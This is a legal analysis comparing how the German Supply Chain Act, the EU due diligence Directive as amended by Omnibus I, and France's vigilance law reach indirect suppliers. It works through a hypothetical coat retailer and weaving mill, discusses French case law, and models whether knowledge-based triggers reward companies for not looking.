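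When several partners could supply the information, the company should, where reasonable, ask the one where harm is most likely. The retailer should then ask the mill itself about its fire exits, since the garment maker may not know the answer and has its own reasons for giving a reassuring one. To do that, the retailer has to know which mill it is. Article 5(3) of the Directive lets business partners withhold trade secrets, but not the identity of direct and indirect partners where the company needs it and can justify the request. A garment maker would therefore find it harder to refuse to name its mills on the grounds that the list is confidential. If the garment maker is based outside the EU, the retailer may still have to rely on its contract to get an answer.

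Tiers still matter in one part of the assessment. Where harm is equally likely or equally severe in several areas, the company may start with those that involve direct partners. If fire exits are as dangerous on the garment maker's sewing floor as in the mill, the retailer may start with the sewing floor. The "or" makes this wording too loose. Read literally, it would let a company start with the less deadly of two areas because a direct supplier works there, as long as harm was equally likely in both. That would conflict with the main rule, which directs the company to the most likely and most severe harm, and a supervisor would have good reason to reject it.

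A partner's position matters again when the company chooses its response. Under Article 10, the appropriate measures depend partly on whether the harm may occur at a subsidiary, a direct partner or an indirect partner, and on how much influence the company has over that partner. So the Directive, like the German Act, expects less of a company with little influence. Unlike the Act, it does not excuse a company from looking for harm because a partner is distant or hard to influence.

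### What a company may miss, and when it must look again

Companies must deal with harm they have identified and harm they *should have* identified. A retailer that skipped scoping could not defend itself by saying it knew nothing about the farms.

According to the preamble to Omnibus I, a company that complies in full but still fails to find a particular harm would not be penalised for missing it. Suppose a retailer's scoping put cotton and weaving at the top, and a button factory in a country with good labour inspection later turned out to have been employing children. The retailer did not assess that factory because nothing pointed to it, and the legislators meant to forgive this kind of miss.

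The EU also lets companies deal with lesser harms later. Under Article 9, a company that cannot tackle every harm at once must rank them only by severity and likelihood. It must deal with the worst within a reasonable time, then go on to the rest. Under a paragraph added by Omnibus I, a company cannot be penalised merely because it has not yet addressed a less significant harm. That paragraph covers only penalties, so whether an injured person could sue still depends largely on national law.

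Ranking risks by severity and likelihood can put problems a company has little power to fix ahead of ones it could fix easily. The retailer may have to spend its first year on cotton farms where it has almost no influence, while a wage dispute at the garment maker that it could settle with one telephone call is left for later. In practice, it would presumably make the call as well. A company can deal with easy problems along the way, as long as it does not use them as an excuse to put off the severe ones.

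Before Omnibus I, companies had to reassess their operations, their partners and their own measures every year. Article 15 now requires this only every five years, a change that Hoffmann and Kullas expected to bring companies the greatest relief. Companies must also reassess without undue delay after a significant change, and whenever there are reasonable grounds to believe that the measures no longer work or that new risks have arisen or may arise. The Council's draft gives moving into a new sector or region, launching a new product, and merging with another company as examples of a significant change. It mentions public information and notifications from outside as grounds for suspecting new risks.

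Much now depends on these exceptions, because a garment maker can change its mills several times in five years. If the retailer reads "significant change" narrowly, a scoping exercise from 2029 could still guide its purchasing in 2034. The longer interval does less damage if the retailer follows the news about its main regions, as a careful company would.

### Suspension as a last resort

Sometimes everything else fails. The company has tried an action plan, changed its own purchasing practices, supported the supplier and sought contractual promises, and the harm goes on. The 2024 text could require it, as a last resort, to end the relationship. Under Articles 10(6) and 11(7) in their present form, it must instead do the following until the harm has been addressed:

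- enter into no new relationship, and extend no existing one, with the business partner in connection with which, or in whose chain of activities, the harm has arisen
- suspend the relationship for the activities concerned, if the law that governs the relationship allows it
- adopt an enhanced action plan without undue delay, if there is a reasonable expectation that it will succeed

The phrase about a partner's chain of activities matters for indirect suppliers because the retailer has no contract with the mill to suspend. The mill belongs to the garment maker's chain, so the retailer must stop placing new business with the garment maker in connection with that cloth, even though the garment maker itself has done nothing wrong. This gives the garment maker a strong reason to put pressure on the mill or find another one. The retailer could still buy scarves that the garment maker makes from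 other cloth, because the suspension covers only the activities in question.

Suspension can also do harm, since weavers may lose their jobs, so the company must first assess whether the consequences would be manifestly more severe than the harm it wants to stop. If so, it need not suspend, but it must be able to justify this to its supervisory authority and must keep the situation under review. If it does suspend, it must give reasonable notice and try to limit the damage. Continuing to buy does not in itself expose the company to penalties or liability as long as it is reasonable to expect the enhanced plan to work.

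This leaves the company considerable discretion, because an optimistic plan can justify staying with a supplier for some time and no court has yet applied the "reasonable expectation" standard. The legislators also considered companies that depend on one or a few suppliers, for which an order to leave would have been very costly. They intended companies to use suspension as leverage and end it as soon as the problem is solved.

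### The coats under both laws

In its first scoping exercise in 2029, the retailer with 6,000 employees and a turnover of EUR 2 billion might find little to worry about in its German warehouses or with its hauliers. Public data might show weak labour inspection where its clothes are sewn, frequent factory fires in the weaving mill's district and widespread child labour in the cotton region. The retailer would then rank cotton growing and weaving first and sewing slightly lower.

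It then studies the cotton region using NGO reports and an industry initiative. It may never learn which farms grew its cotton, but it can find out how common child labour is there, what drives it and which traders buy from the region. For weaving, it asks the garment maker for the mill's name, which it cannot find any other way, and then asks the mill about its exits. With no complaints about either place, the retailer would normally have examined only its direct suppliers, including the garment maker, under the German Act.

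The Directive is not stricter at every point, however:

| Situation | German Act | Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Public data show many fires in the mill's district, but nobody has sent them to the retailer and they are not common knowledge in the industry | No duty to analyse the mill | Scoping should find the district, and an in-depth assessment follows if it ranks among the worst areas |
| A weaver files a credible complaint that names the mill | Substantiated knowledge, so the retailer must analyse and act without undue delay | If the complaint is well founded, the harm counts as identified and the retailer must act |
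| A German printer with a spotless record sells the retailer its labels | Part of the yearly analysis, because it is a direct supplier | Scoping may set it aside, with no questions asked |
| The retailer starts to sell leather jackets | Extra analysis, though lawyers dispute whether it includes the tannery | Reassessment if the change is significant, with the tannery included |

The yearly German analysis may cover hundreds of suppliers that, like the label printer, pose almost no risk. Under the Directive, the retailer can spend that time on its cotton supply instead. But the yearly German review may catch a new problem at the garment maker sooner than a five-year cycle would.

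The possible fines also differ. Article 27 of the Directive sets the maximum at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, for direct and indirect partners alike. For this retailer that is EUR 60 million, against a German maximum of EUR 5 million for failing to analyse the mill. These ceilings give little indication of what a supervisor would impose.

### What Germany and France may keep

Article 4 limits how far national laws may depart from the Directive. The 2024 version made only the core duties to identify, prevent and end harm uniform across the EU. Omnibus I extended this uniformity to all of Articles 8 and 9, most of Articles 10 and 11, and the rules on complaints, monitoring and reporting. Member states may not introduce weaker or stricter due diligence duties in these areas, but they may still be stricter elsewhere, for instance on suspension.

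Germany must replace its knowledge trigger by 26 July 2028 for every company that the Directive covers. The trigger lets companies wait for substantiated knowledge, which falls short of the scoping the Directive requires, and national law cannot set a weaker rule.

The yearly analysis of direct suppliers is more complicated because it is more frequent than the Directive requires. Article 4 applies "without prejudice" to the ban on regression in Article 1(2). Hoffmann and Kullas concluded in April 2025, before Omnibus I loosened that ban, that national rules older than the Directive are exempt from harmonisation, so a member state may keep them. Together, the provisions seem to let Germany either keep or drop the yearly analysis. It is less clear whether Germany could write the old rule into a new transposition law, because that might count as *introducing* a stricter duty.

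Article 4 does not seem to stop Germany from keeping duties for smaller companies, because Article 2, which sets the thresholds for the companies covered, is not on the list of uniform provisions. The competitor with 2,000 employees could then remain under the old trigger while the larger retailer follows risk. The governing parties' plans for transposition make this unlikely.

In France, a vigilance plan limited to established commercial relationships will no longer be enough for companies within the Directive's scope, because the duty to identify harm extends to the whole chain of activities. France must also designate a supervisory authority. A French company with 6,000 employees in France and a turnover of EUR 800 million has duties under the French law now but falls below the Directive's turnover threshold. As in Germany, the legislature can probably choose whether to keep such companies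 under the national law.

Both countries may still pass narrower rules for specific products, services or situations, but it is uncertain how narrow these must be. The preamble to Omnibus I first allows national provisions on "specific sectors of activity", then rules out those that regulate due diligence in an entire sector. A special duty for cotton from one region would probably be allowed, while a due diligence law for the whole clothing trade would probably not.

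The current rules may change again. By 26 July 2031, two years after companies start to comply, the Commission must report on whether to revise the definition of the chain of activities, whether to bring back the lower thresholds of 2024, and whether high-risk sectors need their own approach.

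## How far does France's "established commercial relationship" reach?

Until France transposes the Directive, its 2017 law requires a French company to watch for harm at subcontractors and suppliers with which it has an "established commercial relationship". Neither the German Act nor the Directive uses this phrase. The French law does not define it, and lawyers still disagree about whether a company can have such a relationship with its supplier's supplier.

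### The text and the plan

The duty is in article L. 225-102-1 of the Commercial Code. The Journal officiel's *Ordonnance n° 2023-1142* (2023) renumbered it from L. 225-102-4 and moved the article on damages from L. 225-102-5 to L. 225-102-2. Older commentary uses the old numbers. Before the change, L. 225-102-1 was a reporting rule, which the ordinance repealed.

The Paris civil court, which alone hears cases under the law, set out the current text in a judgment against the oil company TotalEnergies, the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Jugement rendu le 25 Juin 2026* (2026). The plan must contain reasonable measures to identify risks and to prevent serious harm to human rights, to people's health and safety, and to the environment. It covers harm that results from:

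- the company's own activities
- the activities of companies that it controls, directly or indirectly
- the activities of subcontractors or suppliers "with which an established commercial relationship is maintained", where those activities are connected to the relationship

The final condition limits the duty even for close partners. If the garment maker sews coats for the Lyon retailer on one floor and uniforms for another customer upstairs, the retailer's plan has to cover only the coat floor, even though a fire upstairs would also threaten the coat workers.

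The law sets conditions for the plan's five steps, which run from the risk map to monitoring. The company must rank the risks on its map and, in light of the map, regularly assess its subsidiaries and the subcontractors and suppliers in an established commercial relationship. It must also develop the alert mechanism with its representative trade unions.

Since 1 January 2024, certain companies that produce or sell farm or forest products must also include in their vigilance plans measures against deforestation linked to goods and services imported into France. This provision does not mention an established relationship, so it may reach past direct suppliers more easily than the rest of the article.

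Anyone with a legal interest can serve formal notice on a company whose plan falls short. If the company has not complied after three months, a court can order it to comply, with a penalty for delay. Parliament had also wanted a fine, but the Constitutional Council struck it down because the law's terms were too general, including those that determine which businesses and activities a plan covers. The government may fill in the details by decree but has never done so, according to Wolters Kluwer's *(Beyond) cosmetic compliance*. In 2023 the Club des juristes, a French legal think tank, counted "established commercial relationship" among the law's vague notions.

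### A phrase from the law on ending business dealings

The original bill covered subcontractors and suppliers over which the company had a "decisive influence". A National Assembly committee replaced this test in March 2015. Le Loch (2015), in *Amendement n° CL51*, justified the change by citing the 2013 Rana Plaza disaster in Bangladesh, in which a building full of garment workshops collapsed and killed more than a thousand people. She argued that when many international groups order from the same workshop, none of them has a decisive influence over it. A parallel amendment in the National Assembly applied the same reasoning to a buyer whose order is a tiny share of the supplier's turnover.

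Le Loch took the new phrase from the French rule on abrupt termination, which was then in article L. 442-6 of the Commercial Code and is now in L. 442-1. A business that suddenly breaks off an established commercial relationship may owe the other side damages. Suppose a retailer has ordered coats every season for eight years, then announces in June that it won't order any for autumn. The garment maker, which has kept its sewing lines free, can claim compensation because it did not get reasonable notice.

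According to the Assemblée nationale's 2022 evaluation of the vigilance law, courts applying the older rule have required dealings to be regular, significant and stable, but have not required a minimum turnover or a written contract. The Paris Court of Appeal held in 2016 that the notion covers very diverse situations, independently of any contract. In Le Loch's account, each partner must reasonably be able to expect the relationship to continue. Occasional contractors are therefore excluded, though a series of one-off contracts is enough. The Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, treats systematic competitive tendering as a sign that there is no established relationship, even if the same firm wins several times.

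These criteria exist to protect a supplier from its customer, whereas the vigilance law protects workers, other people and the environment. Whether a mill can count on next year's orders matters if it wants compensation for losing them, but matters very little to the safety of a weaver behind a locked fire door. For this reason, the law professor Gérard Jazottes objects to the tendering rule, which, if applied to vigilance, would let a buyer ignore the risks at a subcontractor it keeps choosing.

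### The case for stopping at direct partners

AFEP, an association of large French companies, told the parliamentary evaluators that the vigilance plan does not cover suppliers beyond tier one and that companies follow this interpretation. The origin of the phrase "established commercial relationship" supports AFEP's reading. It comes from the law on abrupt termination, where it describes two parties that deal with each other, so a retailer has no such relationship with a mill from which it has never ordered.

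The practical argument for a narrow reading is that companies have little leverage over remote suppliers. A&O Shearman's *The French Duty Of Vigilance Act* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the law covers suppliers beyond a company's immediate counterparties. If it does, the firm sees force in the view that holding companies liable for harm caused by businesses they can hardly influence would be disproportionate. A&O Shearman has a stake in the answer, since it defended TotalEnergies in the vigilance case. The justice ministry's civil affairs directorate also told the evaluators that nobody could expect a company to take measures for all of its partners, who may be countless and very remote. This explains why the law needs a limit, but the limit need not be at tier one.

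The wording is less clear than AFEP's position suggests. Le Loch's amendment referred to suppliers with which the company itself ("elle") maintains the relationship. The enacted article uses an impersonal construction that leaves open who maintains it. This wording covers at least the suppliers of subsidiaries, and a claimant could argue that the garment maker's long relationship with the mill is enough. But when the Paris court summarised the law in June 2026, it used "elle" again, and later in the judgment it referred to "established contractual relationships" ("relations contractuelles établies"). Companies may well quote both passages, although the court was paraphrasing in a case about another issue, and requiring a contract would be narrower than the statute.

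### The case for the whole chain

The evaluators, Coralie Dubost and Dominique Potier (the 2017 law's rapporteur in the National Assembly), disagreed. They argued that Parliament chose the phrase to include indirect subcontractors like those involved in Rana Plaza, and that a limit at tier one would defeat that purpose. The trade unions and NGOs they heard also opposed any restriction to the first tiers.

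The drafting history only partly supports this. Le Loch's explanation describes the Rana Plaza workshops as businesses with many customers and does not mention how many contracts separated them from the brands. Her amendment solved the problem of buyers having little influence over a supplier, which is different from the problem of buyers being several contracts removed from it. Potier's recollection of what Parliament intended carries some weight, but he and Dubost were also urging the EU to adopt a rule that covered the whole value chain.

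Their practical argument is better. If only direct partners count, a company can shrink its duty by placing an intermediary between itself and the factory. The German Act's rule on sham arrangements addresses such cases, but article L. 225-102-1 has no equivalent. Dubost and Potier suggested looking at how far a buyer dictates what its suppliers do, whatever their tier. They also recommended a decree with a wider definition if the courts read the phrase narrowly, so they were evidently unsure of their own reading. The French Treasury had warned them that judges might, for example, require a contract.

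Jazottes avoids the dispute by treating a direct subcontractor's freedom to subcontract further as a risk that the buyer must consider in its plan, whether or not the buyer has an established relationship with the second-tier firm. So if the garment maker sends half the coats to an unregistered workshop, the retailer has to deal with the workshop because the garment maker's own conduct created the risk. A court could accept this without reading "established commercial relationship" more broadly, so it is perhaps the easiest way to extend the duty beyond tier one. The argument fits the mill less well, because buying cloth is an ordinary purchase and not subcontracting, though the garment maker's choice of mill is also part of its work on the retailer's coats.

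### A single order and a ten-year mill

Suppose the Lyon retailer needs 20,000 scarves for one Christmas season and signs a contract with a workshop it has never used before and does not intend to use again. Under the German Act, the contract would make the workshop a direct supplier. In France, the workshop looks like an occasional contractor, since neither side can expect further orders, and the retailer could probably leave it out of its vigilance plan. This result is awkward because the retailer chose the workshop and set the delivery date that may force the workshop's staff to work through the night.

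A court might decide otherwise, because the justice ministry's directorate thought that judges in vigilance cases could consider how important the goods are in the company's value chain, so that a one-off but substantial order would qualify. Scarves for one season would hardly meet that standard, but a single contract for all of the winter's coats might. If the retailer ordered from the workshop every autumn, the orders would qualify even under the older criteria. But if it held a tender each autumn, the Court of Cassation's case law would count against including the workshop, even if the same workshop always won.

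Suppose a mill has woven the cloth for the retailer's coats for ten years, always through import agents. The dealings are regular, significant and stable, so the difficulty is deciding who is in the relationship, which depends largely on what the agents do. If they sign in the retailer's name, the retailer has a contract with the mill, and the mill belongs in the plan on either reading. If they buy the cloth and resell it on their own account, AFEP's reading would exclude the mill.

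Even then, the retailer may deal directly with the mill. If it approves the samples, specifies the weave and reserves looms a year ahead, a court could find an established relationship, because the test does not require a contract. The case is hardest when the retailer has never heard of the mill, because only the reading that Dubost and Potier favour would clearly include the mill. On that reading, France would reverse the German result, since the plan would cover the distant mill but not the workshop with a contract.

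The cotton farms are a problem for both readings because no single farm has a stable place in the chain. The EU's dropped "established business relationship" had the same problem. Dubost and Potier equate the French phrase with the entire value chain, but the case law they cite does not extend it that far.

### What the courts required of La Poste

The first ruling on the substance of a vigilance plan came in a case that the trade union SUD PTT brought in 2021 against La Poste, the French postal company. The National Law Review's *French Judges Rule on Corporate Duty of Vigilance Obligations* (2025) reports the union's claim that parts of the plan "turned a blind eye" to undocumented workers whom subcontractors employed on work for some of La Poste's subsidiaries.

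On 5 December 2023 the Paris court found the plan inadequate and ordered La Poste to complete it. The Court of Appeal upheld this on 17 June 2025. UGGC Avocats' *Duty Of Care* (2025), a law firm's account of both decisions, sets out the faults:

- The risk map was too general and did not put the serious risks first.
- La Poste assessed its suppliers with a questionnaire, a remote audit of documents and then site visits, but it had not matched these checks to the risks on its map.
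- It had not worked out the alert mechanism together with the unions. It had adapted an existing whistleblowing channel, and the only proof of discussions that it offered was a set of slides.
- Its monitoring consisted of a table of indicators and a short commentary, which did not show whether the measures worked.

The Court of Appeal also held that the law does not require a company to set up a dialogue with stakeholders when it draws up its risk map, or to publish every risk it finds. The company must publish the most serious risks, and its description of them can be brief but must be precise.

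The dispute was about the quality of the plan, not the number of tiers it covered, but the Court of Appeal held that a map must identify the general areas where harm is most likely and most serious. This is close to the wording of Article 8 of the Directive. A company that maps "weaving in this district" has to consider the mills there, whether or not it deals with them. The court stressed that it was applying only French law, but added that national courts must, as far as possible, avoid interpretations that would seriously compromise the Directive's aim once the deadline for transposition has passed. For companies within the Directive's scope, this favours the wider reading of the French phrase.

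### The ranches behind Casino's beef

The pending case most likely to require an answer about indirect suppliers began on 2 March 2021, when a coalition of Indigenous peoples' organisations and NGOs, including Envol Vert, sued the supermarket group Casino in Saint-Étienne. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Casino lawsuit re deforestation in the Amazon filed in France* summarises the claim that Casino's subsidiaries in Brazil and Colombia sold beef connected to deforestation and land grabbing. The ranches are further up the supply chain than the group's meat suppliers, and Dubost and Potier cited Casino as a company that expressly excluded suppliers with which it had no direct relationship.

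The claimants want a new vigilance plan and damages. They also want Casino's subsidiaries to stop selling beef from farms in the Amazon and the Cerrado, Brazil's savanna, until Casino carries out the new measures, according to the law firm Peters & Peters. The case moved to Paris after Parliament gave the court there sole jurisdiction, and the coalition refused mediation in 2022. Envol Vert (2025) announced only in April 2025 that argument on the merits could begin. Envol Vert, a party to the lawsuit, also publicised an estimate by the Brazilian Instituto Centro de Vida that the group's beef was connected to the destruction of up to 526,459 hectares of ecosystems between 2018 and 2023.

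In June 2026, the Climate Litigation Database's *Envol Vert et al. v. Casino* still listed the case as pending. If it reaches judgment, the court may have to decide whether a ranch that sells cattle to a slaughterhouse has an established commercial relationship with anyone in the chain. The newer paragraph on deforestation would hardly help the claimants' case over beef sold in Brazil and Colombia, because it concerns imports into France.

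### Harm that results from the company's own activities

The judgment against TotalEnergies reached people outside the group without relying on the phrase "established commercial relationship". Several NGOs and the city of Paris complained that the company's plan left out its Scope 3 emissions, which result from a company's activities but come from sources it neither owns nor controls, such as customers' engines. TotalEnergies' Scope 3 emissions were 342 million tonnes of CO2 in 2024, compared with 34 million tonnes from the operations that the plan covered. The company replied that its customers' activities were beyond its control and outside the law's scope.

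Customers are neither subcontractors nor suppliers, so an established relationship with them would not have brought them into the plan. The court instead held that the emissions result from the group's own activities, because combustion is inevitable once oil is extracted and sold. TotalEnergies could also calculate the emissions, and it acknowledged that its choice of investments influenced them. According to the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' press release *Jugement du 25 juin 2026* (2026), the company must add Scope 3 to its risk map, with related measures, within six months. The judges refused to prescribe detailed measures or a reduction target. TotalEnergies has appealed, according to Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026), and the case returns to the Paris court on 21 January 2027.

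If the reasoning is upheld on appeal, claimants may try to apply it to harm at suppliers, because the number of tiers does not matter when harm results from the buyer's own conduct. It would not fit locked fire doors, because an order for coats does not inevitably lead to them. It would fit better if a retailer doubled its order and kept the same delivery date, at least if overtime at the mill was predictable. Even then, the mill's owner makes a decision in between, so the link is weaker than the one between selling fuel and burning it.

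The same court awarded damages against the cosmetics group Yves Rocher (Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, *Jugement du 12 mars 2026 dans l'affaire dite « Yves Rocher »*, 2026), but that case concerned a subsidiary, so it does not settle how far "established commercial relationship" reaches either.

### A different duty that stops at the contract

French labour law has its own vigilance duty, which the Court of Cassation confined to direct contractual partners on 4 September 2025 (no. 23-14.121). The decision concerns article L. 8222-1 of the Labour Code, though it is easy to mistake for a ruling on the 2017 law. CMS's *L'obligation de vigilance du maître d'ouvrage ne s'étend pas au sous-traitant* explains that anyone who signs a contract for work or services worth at least EUR 5,000 must check that the other party does not use undeclared labour. The client must collect certain documents when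 it signs and every six months afterwards. A client that fails to do so can become jointly liable for the other party's unpaid taxes and social contributions.

In this case the client had formally accepted its contractor's subcontractor and agreed to pay it directly. URSSAF, the agency that collects social contributions, argued that this created a contractual link between the client and the subcontractor, and the Amiens Court of Appeal agreed. The Court of Cassation disagreed, reasoning that a contract binds only its parties and that a client does not enter into a contract with a subcontractor by accepting it.

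The reasoning does not carry over easily to the Commercial Code. The Labour Code refers to the "cocontractant", the other party to the contract, whereas an established commercial relationship can exist without a contract. The consequences also differ, because the labour rule can make a client pay another firm's debts. A company arguing for the narrow reading of the 2017 law can at most cite the decision as a sign that judges are cautious about obligations towards parties outside a contract.

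The Labour Code extends some of a client's duties to indirect subcontractors. If a body such as a labour inspector or a trade union informs the client in writing that a subcontractor is using undeclared labour, the client must immediately order its own contractor to stop it, or share the financial liability. This works much like substantiated knowledge in the German Act, except that only certain bodies can trigger the duty, and they must do so in writing. For workers posted to France from abroad, the client must check the declarations of every subcontractor it accepts, direct or indirect. An anti-fraud bill, in the version the Senate passed on 18 November 2025, would extend the regular checks for undeclared labour to accepted subcontractors.

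## Does a knowledge trigger reward not knowing?

Under the German Act, and under the French rule on undeclared work, a company's duties towards a distant supplier or subcontractor begin when certain information reaches it. This may give the company a reason to avoid the information. For the coat retailer and the mill, the argument runs like this:

- If the retailer knows that the mill may be locking its fire exits, it must act.
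- Acting costs money.
- If the retailer looks into the mill, it may find out about the exits.
- The retailer therefore does better by not looking.

Knowledge creates a duty under the German Act, but the duty often costs little to meet, because the Act expects less of a retailer with little influence over the mill. A retailer that buys most of the mill's cloth has to do more, so the buyer with the most power to help also has the strongest reason not to know. The cost of meeting the duty also depends on the harm. New bolts for a fire door cost little, while years of unpaid wages for 300 weavers could cost a great deal.

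A retailer can also learn of a problem without looking, since a weaver can complain or a newspaper can publish a story. And most searches would probably find nothing serious, leaving the retailer with the cost of the search but no further duty. The conclusion follows only if ignorance costs less than looking, which depends on what the law treats as knowledge and on who enforces it.

### What counts as knowing

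The most lenient standard is actual knowledge, under which only what the company's staff knew counts. A retailer could leave a weaver's letter unopened and still have no duty.

US courts apply a doctrine called willful blindness to people who arrange not to know. In *Global Tech Appliances*, a 2011 U.S. Supreme Court patent case, the defendant had copied a product that it bought overseas and that carried no patent markings. It then had a lawyer write an opinion on whether its version infringed any patents but, according to the law firm Finnegan, did not tell the lawyer that the version was a copy. The lawyer missed the patent and cleared the product for sale. The Court could see no reason for not telling the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

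For willful blindness, the Court required that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. This standard requires more than recklessness or negligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), the Court had never before applied this criminal law doctrine to a civil patent case. Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that willful blindness is not knowledge.

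A retailer would meet both conditions if its compliance officer was fairly sure that the mill locked its exits and the officer then told the garment maker to leave the mill out of its reports. A retailer that has never wondered about its mills would meet neither. The doctrine therefore applies to a company that avoids confirming a particular fact it already suspects, but not to one that never asks about its deeper tiers.

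The German Act is stricter, because its test of substantiated knowledge does not depend on what the company's staff believed. A one in four chance of a violation can also meet the test, though a US court would probably not call that a "high probability". According to CSR in Deutschland, companies are also expected to keep making reasonable efforts towards transparent supply chains, and need plausible reasons if they fail. A retailer that has never asked the garment maker to name its mills has made no such effort. But the fine for failing to analyse an indirect supplier still depends on substantiated knowledge, so the retailer may fall short of what the government expects without risking that fine.

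The Directive is the strictest of the four standards because it covers harm that a company should have identified as well as harm that it did identify. What the company should have identified depends on the scoping and assessment it was required to do, not on the information it happened to receive.

| What the retailer does | Actual knowledge | Willful blindness | German Act | Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
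| Leaves a weaver's complaint unopened | Protected | Protected, unless it strongly suspected what the letter said | Not protected | Not protected |
| Ignores an NGO report on the mill's district that the whole industry has read | Protected | Usually protected | Not protected if it can trace its cloth to the district with reasonable effort | Not protected if the district ranks among the worst areas |
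| Never looks into an old chain about which nobody has reported anything | Protected | Protected | Protected, at least from the fine | Not protected if scoping should have led it there |

The last row is the strongest case against the German trigger, because the retailer has not avoided any information and nobody can point to a document it should have read.

### What not looking costs

A simple example shows how much the standard matters. Suppose investigating the mill costs the retailer EUR 20,000, the chance of serious harm there is 10 per cent, and an investigation always finds the harm. Remedying it costs EUR 500,000. If the retailer should have known about the harm but did not investigate, the fine is EUR 2 million. A retailer that investigates pays EUR 20,000, plus EUR 500,000 in one case in ten, for an average cost of EUR 70,000.

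| The retailer's choice | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Looks, and remedies any harm it finds | EUR 70,000 |
| Does not look, under an actual-knowledge rule | EUR 0 |
| Does not look, under a should-have-known rule that the authority enforces in one case of harm in ten | EUR 20,000 |
| Does not look, under a should-have-known rule that the authority enforces in one case of harm in two | EUR 100,000 |

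The third figure is a 10 per cent chance of harm, times a 10 per cent chance of enforcement, times EUR 2 million. A retailer that cares only about cost would still not look. It would look if the authority enforced the rule in more than 35 per cent of cases, or in more than 28 per cent if the retailer also had to pay for the remedy once caught. If enforcement stayed at 10 per cent, the fine would have to exceed EUR 7 million to make the retailer look.

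Cheaper searches alone would not change the result, because most of the cost of knowing comes from what the company has to do afterwards. Even if an industry initiative investigated the mill for free, the retailer would still expect to pay EUR 50,000 for the remedy, compared with EUR 20,000 for staying ignorant.

For the retailer with a turnover of EUR 2 billion, the legal ceilings are higher than the fine in the model. At the German maximum of EUR 5 million for failing to analyse an indirect supplier, the retailer would save money by looking once the chance of enforcement reached 14 per cent. At the Directive's ceiling of EUR 60 million, a chance of a little over 1 per cent would be enough. Actual fines would almost certainly be much lower. Enforcement in Germany is also weak at present, and a should-have-known rule that nobody enforces costs a company no more than an actual-knowledge rule.

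In the model, the authority must first discover harm at the mill, which is difficult when the mill is in another country. Checking whether the retailer looked is much easier. If the authority inspected one company in ten and fined every company that had not looked, regardless of harm, a company that did not look would pay EUR 200,000 on average. Inspecting 3.5 per cent of companies would be enough to make looking cheaper. The German Act works this way for direct suppliers, because it requires a yearly analysis even if every supplier is blameless. For the mill, however, BAFA must first show that the retailer had substantiated knowledge. The Directive requires scoping across the whole chain of activities, so a supervisor could presumably penalise a retailer that skipped it, even without proof that any child worked on any farm. That requirement may discourage ignorance more than the words "should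 have" do.

### When a search counts against the company

Some liability rules leave a company worse off if it looks for wrongdoing. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) examines rules that hold a company strictly liable for its employees' wrongdoing, whatever precautions it took. Under such a rule, monitoring lowers the company's expected fines by deterring some misconduct, but raises them by making the authorities more likely to discover the misconduct that remains. Prosecutors can obtain a company's own records, and in a case against the securities firm Princeton Newport they drew evidence from the firm's documents and taped telephone calls.

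In the article's example, five employees break the rules if the firm does not monitor, and the authorities detect each violation with a probability of one in five, so the firm expects to pay one fine. If it monitors, only three employees break the rules, but the probability of detection rises to one in two. The firm then expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring, which leaves it worse off even though it prevented two violations. Raising the fine makes this worse, because monitoring adds half a fine to what the firm expects to pay.

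Arlen and Kraakman propose basing liability on a duty to monitor. A firm that monitors as it should then pays nothing for the wrongs that remain. If the fine is twice the cost of monitoring, the firm in the example monitors because doing so is cheaper. A duty also makes the threat of monitoring more believable. A garment maker has more reason to expect questions about its mills if the law requires the retailer to ask them.

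The German Act and the Directive both generally follow this approach because they require effort rather than results. But under the German Act, the duty to examine an indirect supplier begins only once a company has relevant information. A retailer that voluntarily looks into the mill can therefore acquire a duty that a competitor that doesn't look would not have.

The solution works only if courts or regulators can say how much monitoring is enough. Companies will monitor too little if the standard is too low and waste money if it is too high. Uncertainty about the standard can distort what they do even if courts are right on average. This is a difficulty for the Directive, since the Commission has until July 2027 to explain what scoping requires. Arlen and Kraakman still expect even a poorly specified duty to produce some monitoring, whereas strict liability may produce none.

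They wrote about employees but extend their conclusions to any relationship between a principal and its agents. Those conclusions apply less well to a mill that sells to the retailer's supplier, because the retailer cannot dismiss the mill or cut its pay. Monitoring probably deters the mill less than it would an employee, which would make the problem they describe worse.

Other economists have found that strict liability encourages companies to learn about risk. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarizes Shavell's 1992 paper, *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, as showing that strict liability leads to the socially optimal amount of information, while the effect of negligence rules depends on their details. The difference between the two results seems to depend on whether the harm would be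 detected without a search by the company. If victims and courts will trace an accident to the company anyway, ignorance does not reduce what it pays, and information helps it choose the right precautions. If a wrong may stay hidden, a search can reveal it. Harm at a mill that customers have never heard of is closer to the second situation.

Insurance can also give a company a reason not to know. In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, a company does not know whether its activity is dangerous or safe, but could find out for free. If it doesn't, it can buy insurance at a premium based on the average risk. Finding out would help it choose the right precautions, but it may learn that its activity is dangerous and that it has to spend more on precautions and premiums. A company that dislikes risk may therefore prefer the certainty of an average cost and choose not to find out.

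Bajtelsmit and Thistle note that their analysis of negligence can also apply to regulatory standards backed by financial penalties, but not to sanctions that a company cannot insure against. Under the German Act, a company that receives a large enough fine can lose access to public contracts for up to three years. That loss would be hard to insure against, and it would matter to a retailer that also supplies coats to the police.

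### Information that arrives anyway

Defenders of a knowledge trigger can reply that companies do not control everything they learn. The German Act obliges the retailer to run a complaints procedure that is open to the mill's workers, and a credible complaint would give the retailer knowledge of the harm. In the model, if complaints revealed one harm in four, a retailer that never looked would pay an average of EUR 12,500 for remedies, still far below the EUR 70,000 for a retailer that looked. If complaints revealed every harm, not looking would still be cheaper by the EUR 20,000 cost of the search, but this would matter much less because the retailer would hear about the locked exits anyway, though perhaps only after a fire.

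Officials can also remove the excuse of not knowing by publishing warnings. This works best for well-known dangers, such as child labour in cotton growing. Guidance on a sector is unlikely to name the mill, so the retailer must still be able to connect the warning to its own cloth.

Journalists and NGOs supply more specific information. Blankenbach and Wilks (2024), in *Beyond tier 1*, counted allegations of abuse in the database of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, where they work. They found 285 allegations against 129 German companies in 2020 and 2021, mostly from media and NGO reports:

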